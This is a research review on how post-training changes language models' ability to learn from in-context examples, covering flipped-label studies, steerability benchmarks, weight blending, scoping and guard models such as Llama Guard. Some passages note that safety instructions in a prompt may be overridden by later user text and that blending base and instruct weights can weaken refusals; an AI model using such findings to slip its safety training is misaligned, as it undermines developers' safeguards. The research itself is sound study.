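Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the idea that labels hardly matter. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, using every number of examples from zero up to the most that fit in the prompt. They also recorded the probability the model gave the right label, which can change a lot before the model's top answer does.

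On this measure, random labels nearly always hurt performance whenever the model could do the task at all. For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, they lowered the average logarithm of the right label's probability by 0.51. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, that probability typically fell by about 40%. Kossen and colleagues think that Min and colleagues missed much of this effect because they measured only the top answers, stopped at 16 examples and tested just one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

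The researchers' most direct test of new learning asked models to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages that two of the researchers had sent each other. The messages could not have been in any model's pretraining data, and a guess made without instruction would be right about half the time. Every model except Falcon 7B Instruct did better than guessing. Because the plain Falcon 7B also did better, instruction tuning may have made the smaller model worse at this task, though one pair of models is thin evidence.

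When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels in the examples, the models learned to give flipped answers more often than chance. But they remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first but then made no difference. The models also gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. When the labels switched from normal to flipped halfway through, predictions leaned towards the flipped rule, and when the order was reversed, they leaned towards the normal one. Kossen and colleagues warn that instructions placed in a prompt to make a model safe might likewise fail to overcome its earlier preferences, or might be overridden by whatever a user writes later, though they did not test models trained with RLHF.

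### Instruction tuning and flipped labels

Post-training can strengthen one of these abilities while weakening another. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, compared Google's PaLM base models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. They gave each model 16 examples per class and asked 100 questions from each dataset.

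The researchers flipped the labels in the examples but marked the test questions by the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when every example was flipped. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, never fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was not following the flipped examples. Instruction tuning did help when the labels were the arbitrary words "foo" and "bar", and the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base version by 9.6 points. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improved the learning of new labels but strengthened the model's prior beliefs even more.

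The loss did not occur in every instruction-trained model. In the same experiments, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped, which means it mostly followed the flipped labels. The researchers could not tell how its training differed from that of GPT-3, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that a model can go through post-training and still follow examples that contradict its expectations. Kossen and colleagues reject this work's claim that large models fully override their priors, because the predictions of the large models they tested remained uncertain.

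Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, traced the problem to the training prompts. A typical instruction-tuning prompt states the task in words and gives labels with obvious meanings, so the model can do well in training without using the examples. The researchers therefore trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters.

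They then tested it on flipped labels, and this time they flipped the test answers too, so a higher score meant that the model followed the examples' labels better. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 34.0 points in the 540-billion-parameter model. This brought the models back to about the level of the original base models, but their average accuracy was still not clearly above guessing. On ordinary prompts with an instruction and meaningful labels, however, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%.

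None of this work tested safety training, but it shows that post-training can raise ordinary few-shot scores while making a model less likely to follow unexpected examples. It also shows that the right training data can reverse much of this loss. The models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems, but a developer can still use the experimental designs to check a new safety method.

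### Separate parts of the network

Recognition and learning also depend on different parts of the model. A language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that specialise in each ability, mainly in Llama 3 8B with eight examples per prompt.

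They scored every head by its effect on the label words. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector u, and the model favours a word when its internal state points along that word's vector. For a head whose output is the vector a, the scores are

recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = mean over wrong labels w of a · (u_correct − u_w) / ‖P a‖

where P keeps only the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. A head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative" together. A head with a high learning score pushes it towards the correct label and away from the others.

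Yang and colleagues then switched off the top 3% of heads of each kind, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets:

| Heads removed | Answers that were one of the allowed labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% | full few-shot level |
| Top recognition heads | about 20% | fell drastically |
| Top learning heads | fell by only about 10% | fell by about 30% |

Removing the model's recognition heads mostly stopped it from giving answers of the right kind, while removing its learning heads made it choose badly among the allowed labels.

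Two checks with altered prompts support this division. With the letters of the example texts scrambled, leaving no rule to learn, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, but removing the recognition heads still did great damage. With the labels replaced by arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, the heads that had recognised the old labels mattered much less, while the learning heads mattered as much as before.

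They also ran the reverse experiment. They recorded the output of the recognition heads on few-shot prompts and added it to the model's internal state on prompts with no examples. This raised zero-shot accuracy to the few-shot level. Adding the output of the learning heads helped less on these tasks, but more when the model had to write short film reviews. On familiar classification tasks, then, most of the few-shot gain came from information about which labels to choose from. A model could therefore still pass a test built on such tasks if a safety method damaged its learning heads but left its recognition heads intact.

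### When examples stop helping

A strong model often needs no help with recognition either, and its few-shot gain shrinks towards zero. This effect, called saturation, is partly arithmetical, because a model with zero-shot accuracy Z can gain at most 100% − Z. Less obviously, it also concerns how developers read the answers.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on mathematics problems, using examples with full worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, zero-shot prompts did better than few-shot ones once Cheng and colleagues corrected the standard scoring script. The script took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it misread replies that put the answer in a marked box, as models often did without examples. This error had made the examples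 seem to help.

The examples mainly taught the models to finish in a form that the script could read. Under the old script, even examples with "xxx" in place of the question and the working helped somewhat, as long as they kept the closing phrase "So the answer is". Under the corrected script, seven ways of choosing eight examples mostly scored no higher than zero-shot prompting. Examples with solutions written by stronger models did better than the traditional ones and occasionally beat zero-shot prompting, as they did for Qwen2.5 72B on harder problems. That model usually did just as well after the researchers blanked out half the text in its examples.

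Weaker and older models still benefited from examples, even with the scoring corrected. Llama 2 7B, the model that Bach and colleagues repaired, was one of them, so their few-shot gains come from a model that examples could still improve.

Examples can also lower a score. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, described penalty shoot-outs to 14 models and asked who had won. Some games had normal rules and others had altered ones, such as a point for every miss, and the prompt always stated the rules. The models averaged 94.6% without examples and 81.8% with three solved games before the question. In games where misses scored the points, adding examples lowered Gemma 2 27B's score from 48% to 7%. Qwen2.5 72B scored at least 95% under every set of rules, with or without examples.

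Scores under normal rules fell by almost as much, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so strange rules can't be the main reason for the drop. Part of it comes from the design, because Albright and colleagues took all their few-shot questions, including the one the model had to answer, from the half of the zero-shot questions that models had found hardest. Choosing the harder half can at most double the error rate, from 5.4% to 10.8%, but the actual rate was 18.2%, so the examples probably did some harm as well. The researchers suspect, but are not sure, that the question-and-answer layout was unfamiliar to the models. Without examples, the two models built for step-by-step reasoning had scored 100% on every set of rules, so their scores could not improve.

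### Telling rigidity from saturation

A gain near zero can mean that a model ignores its examples or that it had no need of them. One useful control is to run the few-shot test a second time with random labels. If F_correct and F_random are the two few-shot scores, the gain splits into two parts:

G = (F_random − Z) + (F_correct − F_random)

F_random − Z measures what the model gains from seeing the format, the subject and the possible answers. F_correct − F_random measures what it gains from seeing each input paired with its correct label. If a model scores 60% with no examples (Z), 70% with random labels (F_random) and 72% with correct ones (F_correct), it gains 10 of the 12 points even when the examples contain no rule to learn. The split is rough, because a capable model may detect that the labels are random and start answering at random itself, which makes the correct pairing look more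 important than it is.

A better check uses the housing office's private rule, with the instruction removed from the prompt and "A" and "B" in place of "today" and "this month". With no examples, a model should then be right about half the time if the two labels are equally common, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Comparing its gain on this private rule with its gain on a familiar task narrows down the explanation:

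| Familiar task, zero-shot | Familiar task, gain | Private rule, gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | Large | It needed no help with the familiar task |
| High | Near zero | Near zero | It knows the task but did not learn the new rule |
| Low | Large | Near zero | The examples supplied the format or identified the task |
| Low | Near zero | Near zero | It lacks the skill or ignores the examples |

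The private rule should be simple and the prompt should contain enough examples, perhaps 16 or 32, since the older models needed that many to learn even easy rules. It also helps to record the probability of the right answer, which may still be rising after accuracy has levelled off. Many small models failed such tests before any safety training, so a failure on the private rule does not by itself count against a safety method, and the developer has to give the untreated model the same test.

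### Unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-2

The best-known public test of this kind is ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a set of visual puzzles designed so that nobody could prepare for any particular one. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle requires the solver to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. Members of the public solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and every puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two people.

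Without the example pairs, a model would have no rule to apply and almost no chance of producing the right grid. Nearly all of its score is therefore few-shot gain, and familiarity with the format alone isn't enough to achieve it.

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, though it solved 53% of the puzzles in the easier first edition. Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5% as noise. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a verified score of 95.8%, at a cost of 50 cents per puzzle. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the score in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

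Astra is a safety-trained model. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted when Astra refuses high-risk requests after finding that the model had become easier to trick. So safety training does not prevent a model from inferring unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples. It is unknown how much the training reduced this ability in Astra, because ARC Prize's results include no copy of the model without it. The rise from 3.0% doesn't measure that effect, since o3 and Astra differ in far more than their safety training.

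The puzzles also never test whether a model can go against a habit from post-training, which in-context steerability requires. Staff at Every, a media company that tried Astra on its own work, reported that it had strong design defaults but could not vary them.

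## What post-training does to a model's ability to follow examples

Post-training usually leaves a model able to use examples of a familiar task, but it often makes the model worse at following examples that go against its defaults. Early studies tested only familiar tasks, so they missed this difference.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of ordinary ability caused by training a model to behave as people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports one in InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3 using RLHF. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including HellaSwag, reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The losses appeared in both few-shot and zero-shot tests. Mixing pretraining text into the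 RLHF stage removed much of the loss, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and some reading tasks.

Later work found smaller losses in few-shot performance, and their size depended on the training method. Sparrow showed no significant loss on few-shot MMLU. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel trained a model on answers accompanied by written judgements of which was better. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on a set of few-shot tasks, while their method raised it moderately.

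In nearly all of these tests, the right answer is the same for every user, so they can't show whether a model would follow examples from someone whose answers differ from its own.

### When the examples describe one person

Sorensen and colleagues built a collection of tests, Spectrum Suite, to measure this ability. It contains over 90 tasks drawn from more than 40 data sources. In many of the tasks, all the examples in a prompt come from one person. A prompt might give one respondent's answers to several questions in the World Values Survey, an international poll, and the model has to predict that person's answer to the next. Other tasks involve predicting a simulated traveller's choice of flight or the next draw from an unknown random distribution. The most common answer may be a reasonable first guess, but the model has to change its prediction when the examples support a different one.

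The researchers compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. (An instruct model is the version that a developer releases after post-training.) They tried three prompt layouts on each instruct model and kept the best, so that an unfamiliar layout would not count against it. Besides accuracy, they measured the loss on each answer:

loss = −ln P(yₖ | z, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁), xₖ)

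Here z is a description of the task, the pairs are the examples so far, xₖ is the new question and yₖ is the answer the person actually gave. They averaged both measures over prompts with different numbers of examples.

They then ran the same experiment on eight ordinary benchmarks, where examples only need to elicit knowledge or skill. The table shows in how many comparisons instruction tuning made a statistically significant difference.

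| Tasks and measure | Comparisons | Instruct model worse | No clear difference | Instruct model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, loss on fixed options | 75 | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steerability, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary benchmarks, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts in the first and last rows each add up to one less than the stated total, but this doesn't change the pattern. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant rises and two significant falls in 76 comparisons, far fewer falls than the 35 found. Two of the seven rises came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. Some of the ordinary benchmarks were small, so a slight loss there could have gone unnoticed.

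Those benchmarks included ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, so Bach and colleagues' few-shot test of their safety repair could have missed a loss of steerability.

On some tasks, the probabilities the model gave to answers worsened far more than its accuracy. For Gemma on the World Values Survey, accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to the respondent's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 percentage points to 22.3. The model still picks the right option about as often, but it is nearly certain even when it is wrong, so a few contrary examples may not be enough to change its answer.

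Llama's accuracy on the survey fell slightly more, by 2.2 points, but its loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76. Across the tasks with fixed options, its loss rose significantly in 11 of 25 comparisons, while Gemma's and Qwen's rose significantly in all 50 of theirs. All three models had been post-trained, so the difference suggests that how a model is post-trained matters a great deal.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, it may concentrate too much on tasks with a single right answer, or developers may have fitted their models to particular benchmarks. The results don't distinguish between these causes. The comparison also uses few-shot scores without subtracting each model's zero-shot score, so an instruct model could score lower because it started from a poorer guess about the person, because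 it responded less to the examples, or both.

### Training on many examples at once

To avoid the loss, Sorensen and colleagues developed Spectrum Tuning, an alternative form of post-training. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many examples in random order, and the model learns only from the outputs. The model has only the description to guide its first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. It can predict later outputs better by using the earlier examples. They also drop the description from about a fifth of the sequences, so the model must work out the task from the examples alone.

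They trained the three base models on 38,800 such sequences and tested them on tasks from other data sources. On tasks with fixed options, the tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less. It rose in three comparisons, fell in two and tied in ten. On free text, 28 of 33 comparisons were ties.

Because these models started from base versions, the results mainly show how to post-train a model without losing steerability. Another experiment tested whether the same training could restore steerability in instruct models. The next table gives averages over the three model families, with each score divided by the standard Spectrum-tuned model's score.

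| Model | Loss on fixed options | Accuracy on fixed options | Loss on free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Instruct | 2.62 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Base, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruct, then Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The retrained instruct models closed about five-sixths of their gap with the base models on free text and overtook them on fixed options. A fairly short period of further training could mostly undo this effect of instruction tuning.

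For steerability, the arrangement of the training examples seems to have mattered more than their subject. The average loss on fixed options was 1.03 whether the researchers trained on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite or 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability questions laid out in the same way. Much of the benefit apparently came from having to use earlier examples to predict later ones, and the symbol-tuning results on flipped labels also suggested this. The Spectrum data did help the models give more varied answers. From three examples and no description, they produced about 36 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 21 after training on capability questions.

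Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good chat assistant. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, the instruct version of Gemma scored 53.8% and the Spectrum-tuned version 5.9%. On a test of following precise instructions, the scores were 81% and 41%. The tuned models also have no safety guardrails and try to follow any description and examples, whatever the content. Sorensen and colleagues think it should be possible to add refusals but left this to later work. Their experiments therefore don't show whether one model can be as safe as an assistant and as steerable as a base model. They also don't cover models with more than 14 billion parameters.

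### Training a model towards one side

Released instruct models differ from their base versions in many ways. Dierking and colleagues isolated one possible cause by training models to favor one side of a disagreement over values and testing them as training progressed.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, grouped into six cultural dimensions. For comfort with uncertainty, a typical question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither answer is wrong, and each clearly belongs to one side of the dimension. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, making twelve training runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained, so its results show the effect of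 additional one-sided training.

They looked for two effects. Default collapse means a model almost always takes one side when the prompt doesn't ask for either. Steerability loss means it becomes less able to take the other side when told to. In the steering test, the prompt described one side as a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

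Llama 3.1's steerability fell from 88% before training to 27% after 48 training steps, and to 0.9% by the end of training, after three passes through the training questions. By then, the model chose the side it was trained on for nearly every new question, regardless of the prompt.

When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely onto one behaviour at every training strength they tried. Steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting but fell below 25% at the strongest. A developer can therefore give a model a firm default and still leave it able to switch when asked, if the training is light enough.

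In the RLHF runs, the researchers made some of the raters' judgements disagree with the rest and trained a reward model on the mixture. When a quarter of the judgements disagreed with the majority, the strongest training still produced the majority's answer by default on 93% of questions, about the same as when the judgements were unanimous. With a 55–45 split, it did so on 70%.

These RLHF figures may be unreliable because the test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, and after training the models often gave most of their probability to something else. When the models wrote free answers instead, the strength of training no longer predicted the loss of steerability. The models with the weakest reward pressure were among the hardest to steer, and the length of training seemed to matter more.

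Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the training objective to prevent default collapse:

maximise E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) · KL(p ‖ q)

The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model π₀. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the last term, p is the mix of perspectives in the model's answers, q is the mix the developer has chosen, and a smaller η enforces that mix more strictly. In two small trials, a version of this method moved the model's answers on one dimension closer to the chosen mix while the reward pushed the model to one side of another dimension. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

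### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take the other side may have lost the ability to identify which answer that side would give, or it may still be able to identify the answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and they separate them with a recognition test. The model is given the same question, the same two answers and the same description of one side, but it only has to pick the answer that fits the description. It passes if it picks correctly for both sides.

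| Recognises both sides' answers | Follows both instructions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Steerable |
| Yes | No | "Won't" |
| No | No | "Can't" |

Most of the failures occurred because the model could not recognise what the examples called for. In Llama, recognition fell from 76% to 11% as steerability disappeared, and on only a small share of questions did the model recognise what was called for but not do it.

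The researchers then fine-tuned the trained Llama models on recognition questions alone, with no prompts asking them to adopt a side. The table gives results on new questions, averaged over the twelve runs.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
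| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

On average, steerability returned and the model mostly kept the default it had learned from the one-sided training. Every run recovered at least 77% steerability, but in one run the model kept its trained default on only 35% of questions.

This is good evidence that developers can repair steerability without giving up the default, but weaker evidence that the model had lost its understanding of the other side. A model that guessed at random would pass both halves of the recognition test about a quarter of the time, and one that always picked the trained side would never pass. A score of 11% therefore suggests that the model tended to pick one answer more than it suggests ignorance. The recognition prompts also closely resemble the steering prompts, so learning to answer one may have transferred directly to the other, as Dierking and colleagues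 acknowledge.

The models' free-form answers support this doubt. The researchers removed the answer options, asked the models to respond in their own words and had another model rate the responses from 1 to 7 (4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side). When prompted for the side opposed to training, the final Llama models scored 5.12, down from 6.28 before training. They still argued for that side on average, even though they almost never chose its option in the multiple-choice test. All of the training used multiple-choice questions, so part of the collapse may be specific to that format.

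The link between recognition and steerability also did not hold in a second dataset, political questions from Pew surveys. One-sided training lowered Llama's steerability from 46% to 31% but raised its recognition from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability to 66%, so it may be a useful remedy even when lost recognition didn't cause the drop in steerability.

These experiments steered models only with instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about examples. With examples, the model has to infer which side to take instead of being told. A model that can't match an answer to a side described in plain words would presumably struggle to identify that side from examples, but the experiments did not test this. Examples could also succeed where an instruction fails, because they give the model answers to imitate.

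### Turning instruction tuning down

If post-training weakens few-shot performance, partly reversing it should help. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tested this at Bloomberg with partial adaptation, a technique that blends the weights of a base model and its instruct version:

W(λ) = W_base + λ · (W_instruct − W_base)

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the instruct model. Values in between give a model with weaker instruction tuning, without further training. The researchers tried nine values of λ on 18 open models and scored each blend on 21 few-shot tasks, such as classification, finding names in a text and answering questions from a document. They drew new random demonstrations for every test question to average out the effect of lucky or unlucky choices.

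For all 18 models, the best few-shot score came from a version with less than full instruction tuning. For 17 of them, a blend beat both the base and instruct versions. The table gives five of the results. Its last column shows how far the best blend's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate fell below the instruct model's.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
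| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 (λ = 5/8) | −4.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (λ = 2/8) | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (λ = 4/8) | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 (λ = 5/8) | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (λ = 5/8) | −0.9 |

The improvements are mostly a few points, and choosing the best of nine blends on the same tasks used for the final score somewhat inflates them. The loss in instruction following varied widely. For some large models, a more cautious blend gave most of the benefit with almost no loss. Llama 2 70B, for example, gained a relative 5.9% over its instruct version, while its win rate fell by no more than 1%.

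Instruction tuning didn't always harm few-shot performance in these results. The full instruct model beat its base version in 9 of the 18 cases, and on average the two were only 0.3 points apart. This agrees with what Sorensen and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks. Instruct models may also be improving relative to their base versions over time. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, all four base models beat their instruct versions, but from Llama 3.1 onwards all five instruct models beat their base versions.

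Part of the benefit may come from shorter answers. İrsoy and colleagues point out that instruct models tend to be chatty, which causes problems when a scoring program expects a single label or name. A blend that only answers more briefly would score higher without having learned any more from its examples. They report no zero-shot scores, so the gain from adding examples is unknown.

Partial adaptation could weaken a safety-trained model's refusals as well as its chattiness, because it reduces the difference between the instruct and base weights, which includes whatever safety training contributed. İrsoy and colleagues measured few-shot performance and instruction following, but not harmful replies. Developers should test for these before using the technique in a public assistant.

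### How much of the loss comes from safety training

None of these comparisons isolates safety training. A released instruct model has usually been trained to follow instructions, write in a certain format, solve problems with checkable answers, please raters and refuse harmful requests. When such a model does worse than its base version, one or more parts of this training could be responsible. Sorensen and colleagues suggest comparing models at successive stages of post-training but did not do so. Dierking and colleagues controlled the training closely, but their questions concern cultural values and involve no harmful requests or refusals.

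They also tested each model only on the dimension it was trained on, so the results don't show whether the effect spreads to other dimensions, which is the important question for safety. Developers want a model to resist steering towards harmful behaviour, so a loss of steerability in that direction is a success. It becomes a problem only if the model also gets worse at adopting a user's writing style or a company's rules for sorting its mail.

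*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) makes a rare comparison of training stages, using the Olmo 3 family. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3's developers trained two separate branches. The Instruct branch learned from conversations, instructions and explicit safety data, with reinforcement learning that rewarded replies people preferred and refusals of harmful requests. The Think branch learned mainly from reasoning about mathematics, code and science, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

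Clark's method trains a small add-on to the model's weights instead of putting examples in the prompt. The add-on can push the model's internal state towards honesty or dishonesty, and the method tests whether this changes the model's answers to moral dilemmas. The score, which has a maximum of 100, rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in the wrong direction or when answers to unrelated questions change.

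| Stage | Instruct branch | Think branch |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 6.4 |

Clark suggests that safety-focused training installs filters that block attempts to change the model's persona, while reasoning training keeps the model's internal structure flexible. The figures are too weak to support this. They all lie between 0 and 6.4, and the method's scores typically vary by about 5 to 7 points between training runs that differ only in random seed. The base model scored 0.0, so post-training did not remove any existing steerability. The two branches also differ in much more than safety data, and the Think branch had some safety data too.

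A control condition in the same work comes closer to steering through the prompt. Clark told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and scored its answers in the same way. In the Instruct branch, the score was 10.8 after supervised fine-tuning and zero after DPO and reinforcement learning, which would fit the idea that later stages made the model resist. But the Think branch scored zero at every stage, despite its lighter emphasis on safety. The developers may also have wanted the models to refuse to play a dishonest person.

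To test the effect of safety training directly, researchers could put one base model through the same post-training twice, once with the safety data and once with an equal amount of harmless data in its place. They could then give both models the Spectrum Suite tasks, with and without examples. If the safety-trained copy gained less from the examples, they could attribute the difference to safety training. Until somebody does this, the published losses are evidence about post-training as a whole.

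### When adapting to a new task is a failure

Some developers want to prevent a model from taking on new tasks. A bank may want its assistant to answer questions about accounts but decline to write poems or solve physics problems, even though both are harmless. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) calls this scoping and compares methods for it across three model families. The methods include instructions in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and circuit breakers, a technique that disrupts the model's internal state when it receives an unwanted request. Supervised fine-tuning worked best when the training data included a wide variety of irrelevant requests. Circuit breakers did well with less variety, and applying the two methods in sequence often combined their benefits.

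In a model of this kind, a few-shot gain on a task outside its scope would be a defect. If a customer pastes three solved physics problems into the chat and adds an unsolved fourth, the bank's assistant should still decline to solve it. Sorensen and colleagues set out to preserve a model's ability to follow whatever pattern the examples establish, but the bank wants to limit that ability.

But a restricted model may still need to learn from examples within its own job. The housing office described earlier could limit its model to tenants' messages and still expect it to learn the office's private rule for what counts as urgent. Its developers should therefore run two few-shot tests. The first should check that examples raise the model's score on tenants' messages. The second should check that the model refuses physics problems with or without examples, since a high few-shot score there would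 mean that the restriction had failed.

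## Changing the safety rules themselves with a few examples

A bank's assistant that declines physics problems follows a rule that the bank fixed during training. Other owners want to write the rule down and edit it whenever they need to. A guard model allows this if it takes two inputs, a list of rules and an item to label. A gaming forum might use this prompt:

The forum's rules prohibit explaining how to cheat in online matches, giving away a story's ending in a title, and offering accounts for sale.

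Post: This script shows you players through walls in ranked matches.
Verdict: remove, rule 1

Post: Has anyone been banned for using a wall script?
Verdict: keep

Post: Typing this code in the solo story gives you endless gold.
Verdict:
```

The right verdict is "keep", because rule 1 covers only online matches. If the owner deleted "in online matches" from the rule, the right verdict on the same post would be "remove, rule 1". The question about bans is the more useful of the two demonstrations, because the forum allows the question even though it mentions cheating.

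A model could label the wall-script post correctly without reading the rules, since most forums would remove it. It is therefore hard to tell from correct labels whether the model applied the policy in the prompt or only did task recognition, treating the prompt as the familiar job of spotting bad content.

### Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta made an early guard model of this kind by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on about 10,500 labelled prompts and replies. Every training prompt contained a list of prohibited categories, such as criminal planning. To make the model use the list, they removed the violated categories from the lists in some prompts and changed the correct label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so the model could not memorise them.

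They then tested the model on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under a different policy. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall is the share of violations that the model flags. The area summarises both across all flagging thresholds, and its maximum is 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, not adapted | 0.837 |
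| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with category descriptions and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation model | 0.856 |

The examples helped more than the list of categories did, and with them Llama Guard outperformed a model that OpenAI had trained for its own policy. The answer format can't explain this gain, because Llama Guard had already been trained to reply "safe" or "unsafe". But Llama Guard scored 0.837 before it had any information about OpenAI's policy, and adaptation added only 0.035, so most of its performance came from what the two policies have in common.

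Scores were lower when the model also had to identify the right category. Unlike OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard's own do not separate hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence in general. Examples improved these scores too, so they probably gave the model some information about the boundaries between OpenAI's categories.

### Five examples of a new rule

A harder case arises when a new kind of abuse appears and the developer has only a handful of reports. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues studied this at Google in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023). They trained PaLM 62B as a classifier on four safety rules, then gave it five examples of a fifth rule, picked at random because developers can't choose which violations users will report first.

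They ran the experiment on two datasets, holding out each of five rules in turn. One asks how morally acceptable an action is, on a five-point scale, and the other asks whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic. They scored the moral judgements by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the toxic comments, they used AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random violation above a random acceptable comment. The table shows their results averaged over the five held-out rules.

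| Method | Moral judgements, F1 | Toxic comments, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No examples of the new rule | 22.9% | 0.73 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 23.9% | 0.75 |
| Prompt tuning on the five examples | 23.4% | 0.77 |
| LoRA on the five examples | 25.4% | 0.79 |
| Prompt tuning on the five plus 100 similar old examples | 37.2% | 0.90 |

Prompt tuning is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short string of numbers placed before the input. Here it adjusted about 50,000 values, compared with 62 billion in the model. Balashankar and colleagues conclude that no method improved on the original classifier with only five examples. That is roughly right for the moral judgements but too strong for the toxic comments, where prompt tuning and LoRA both helped.

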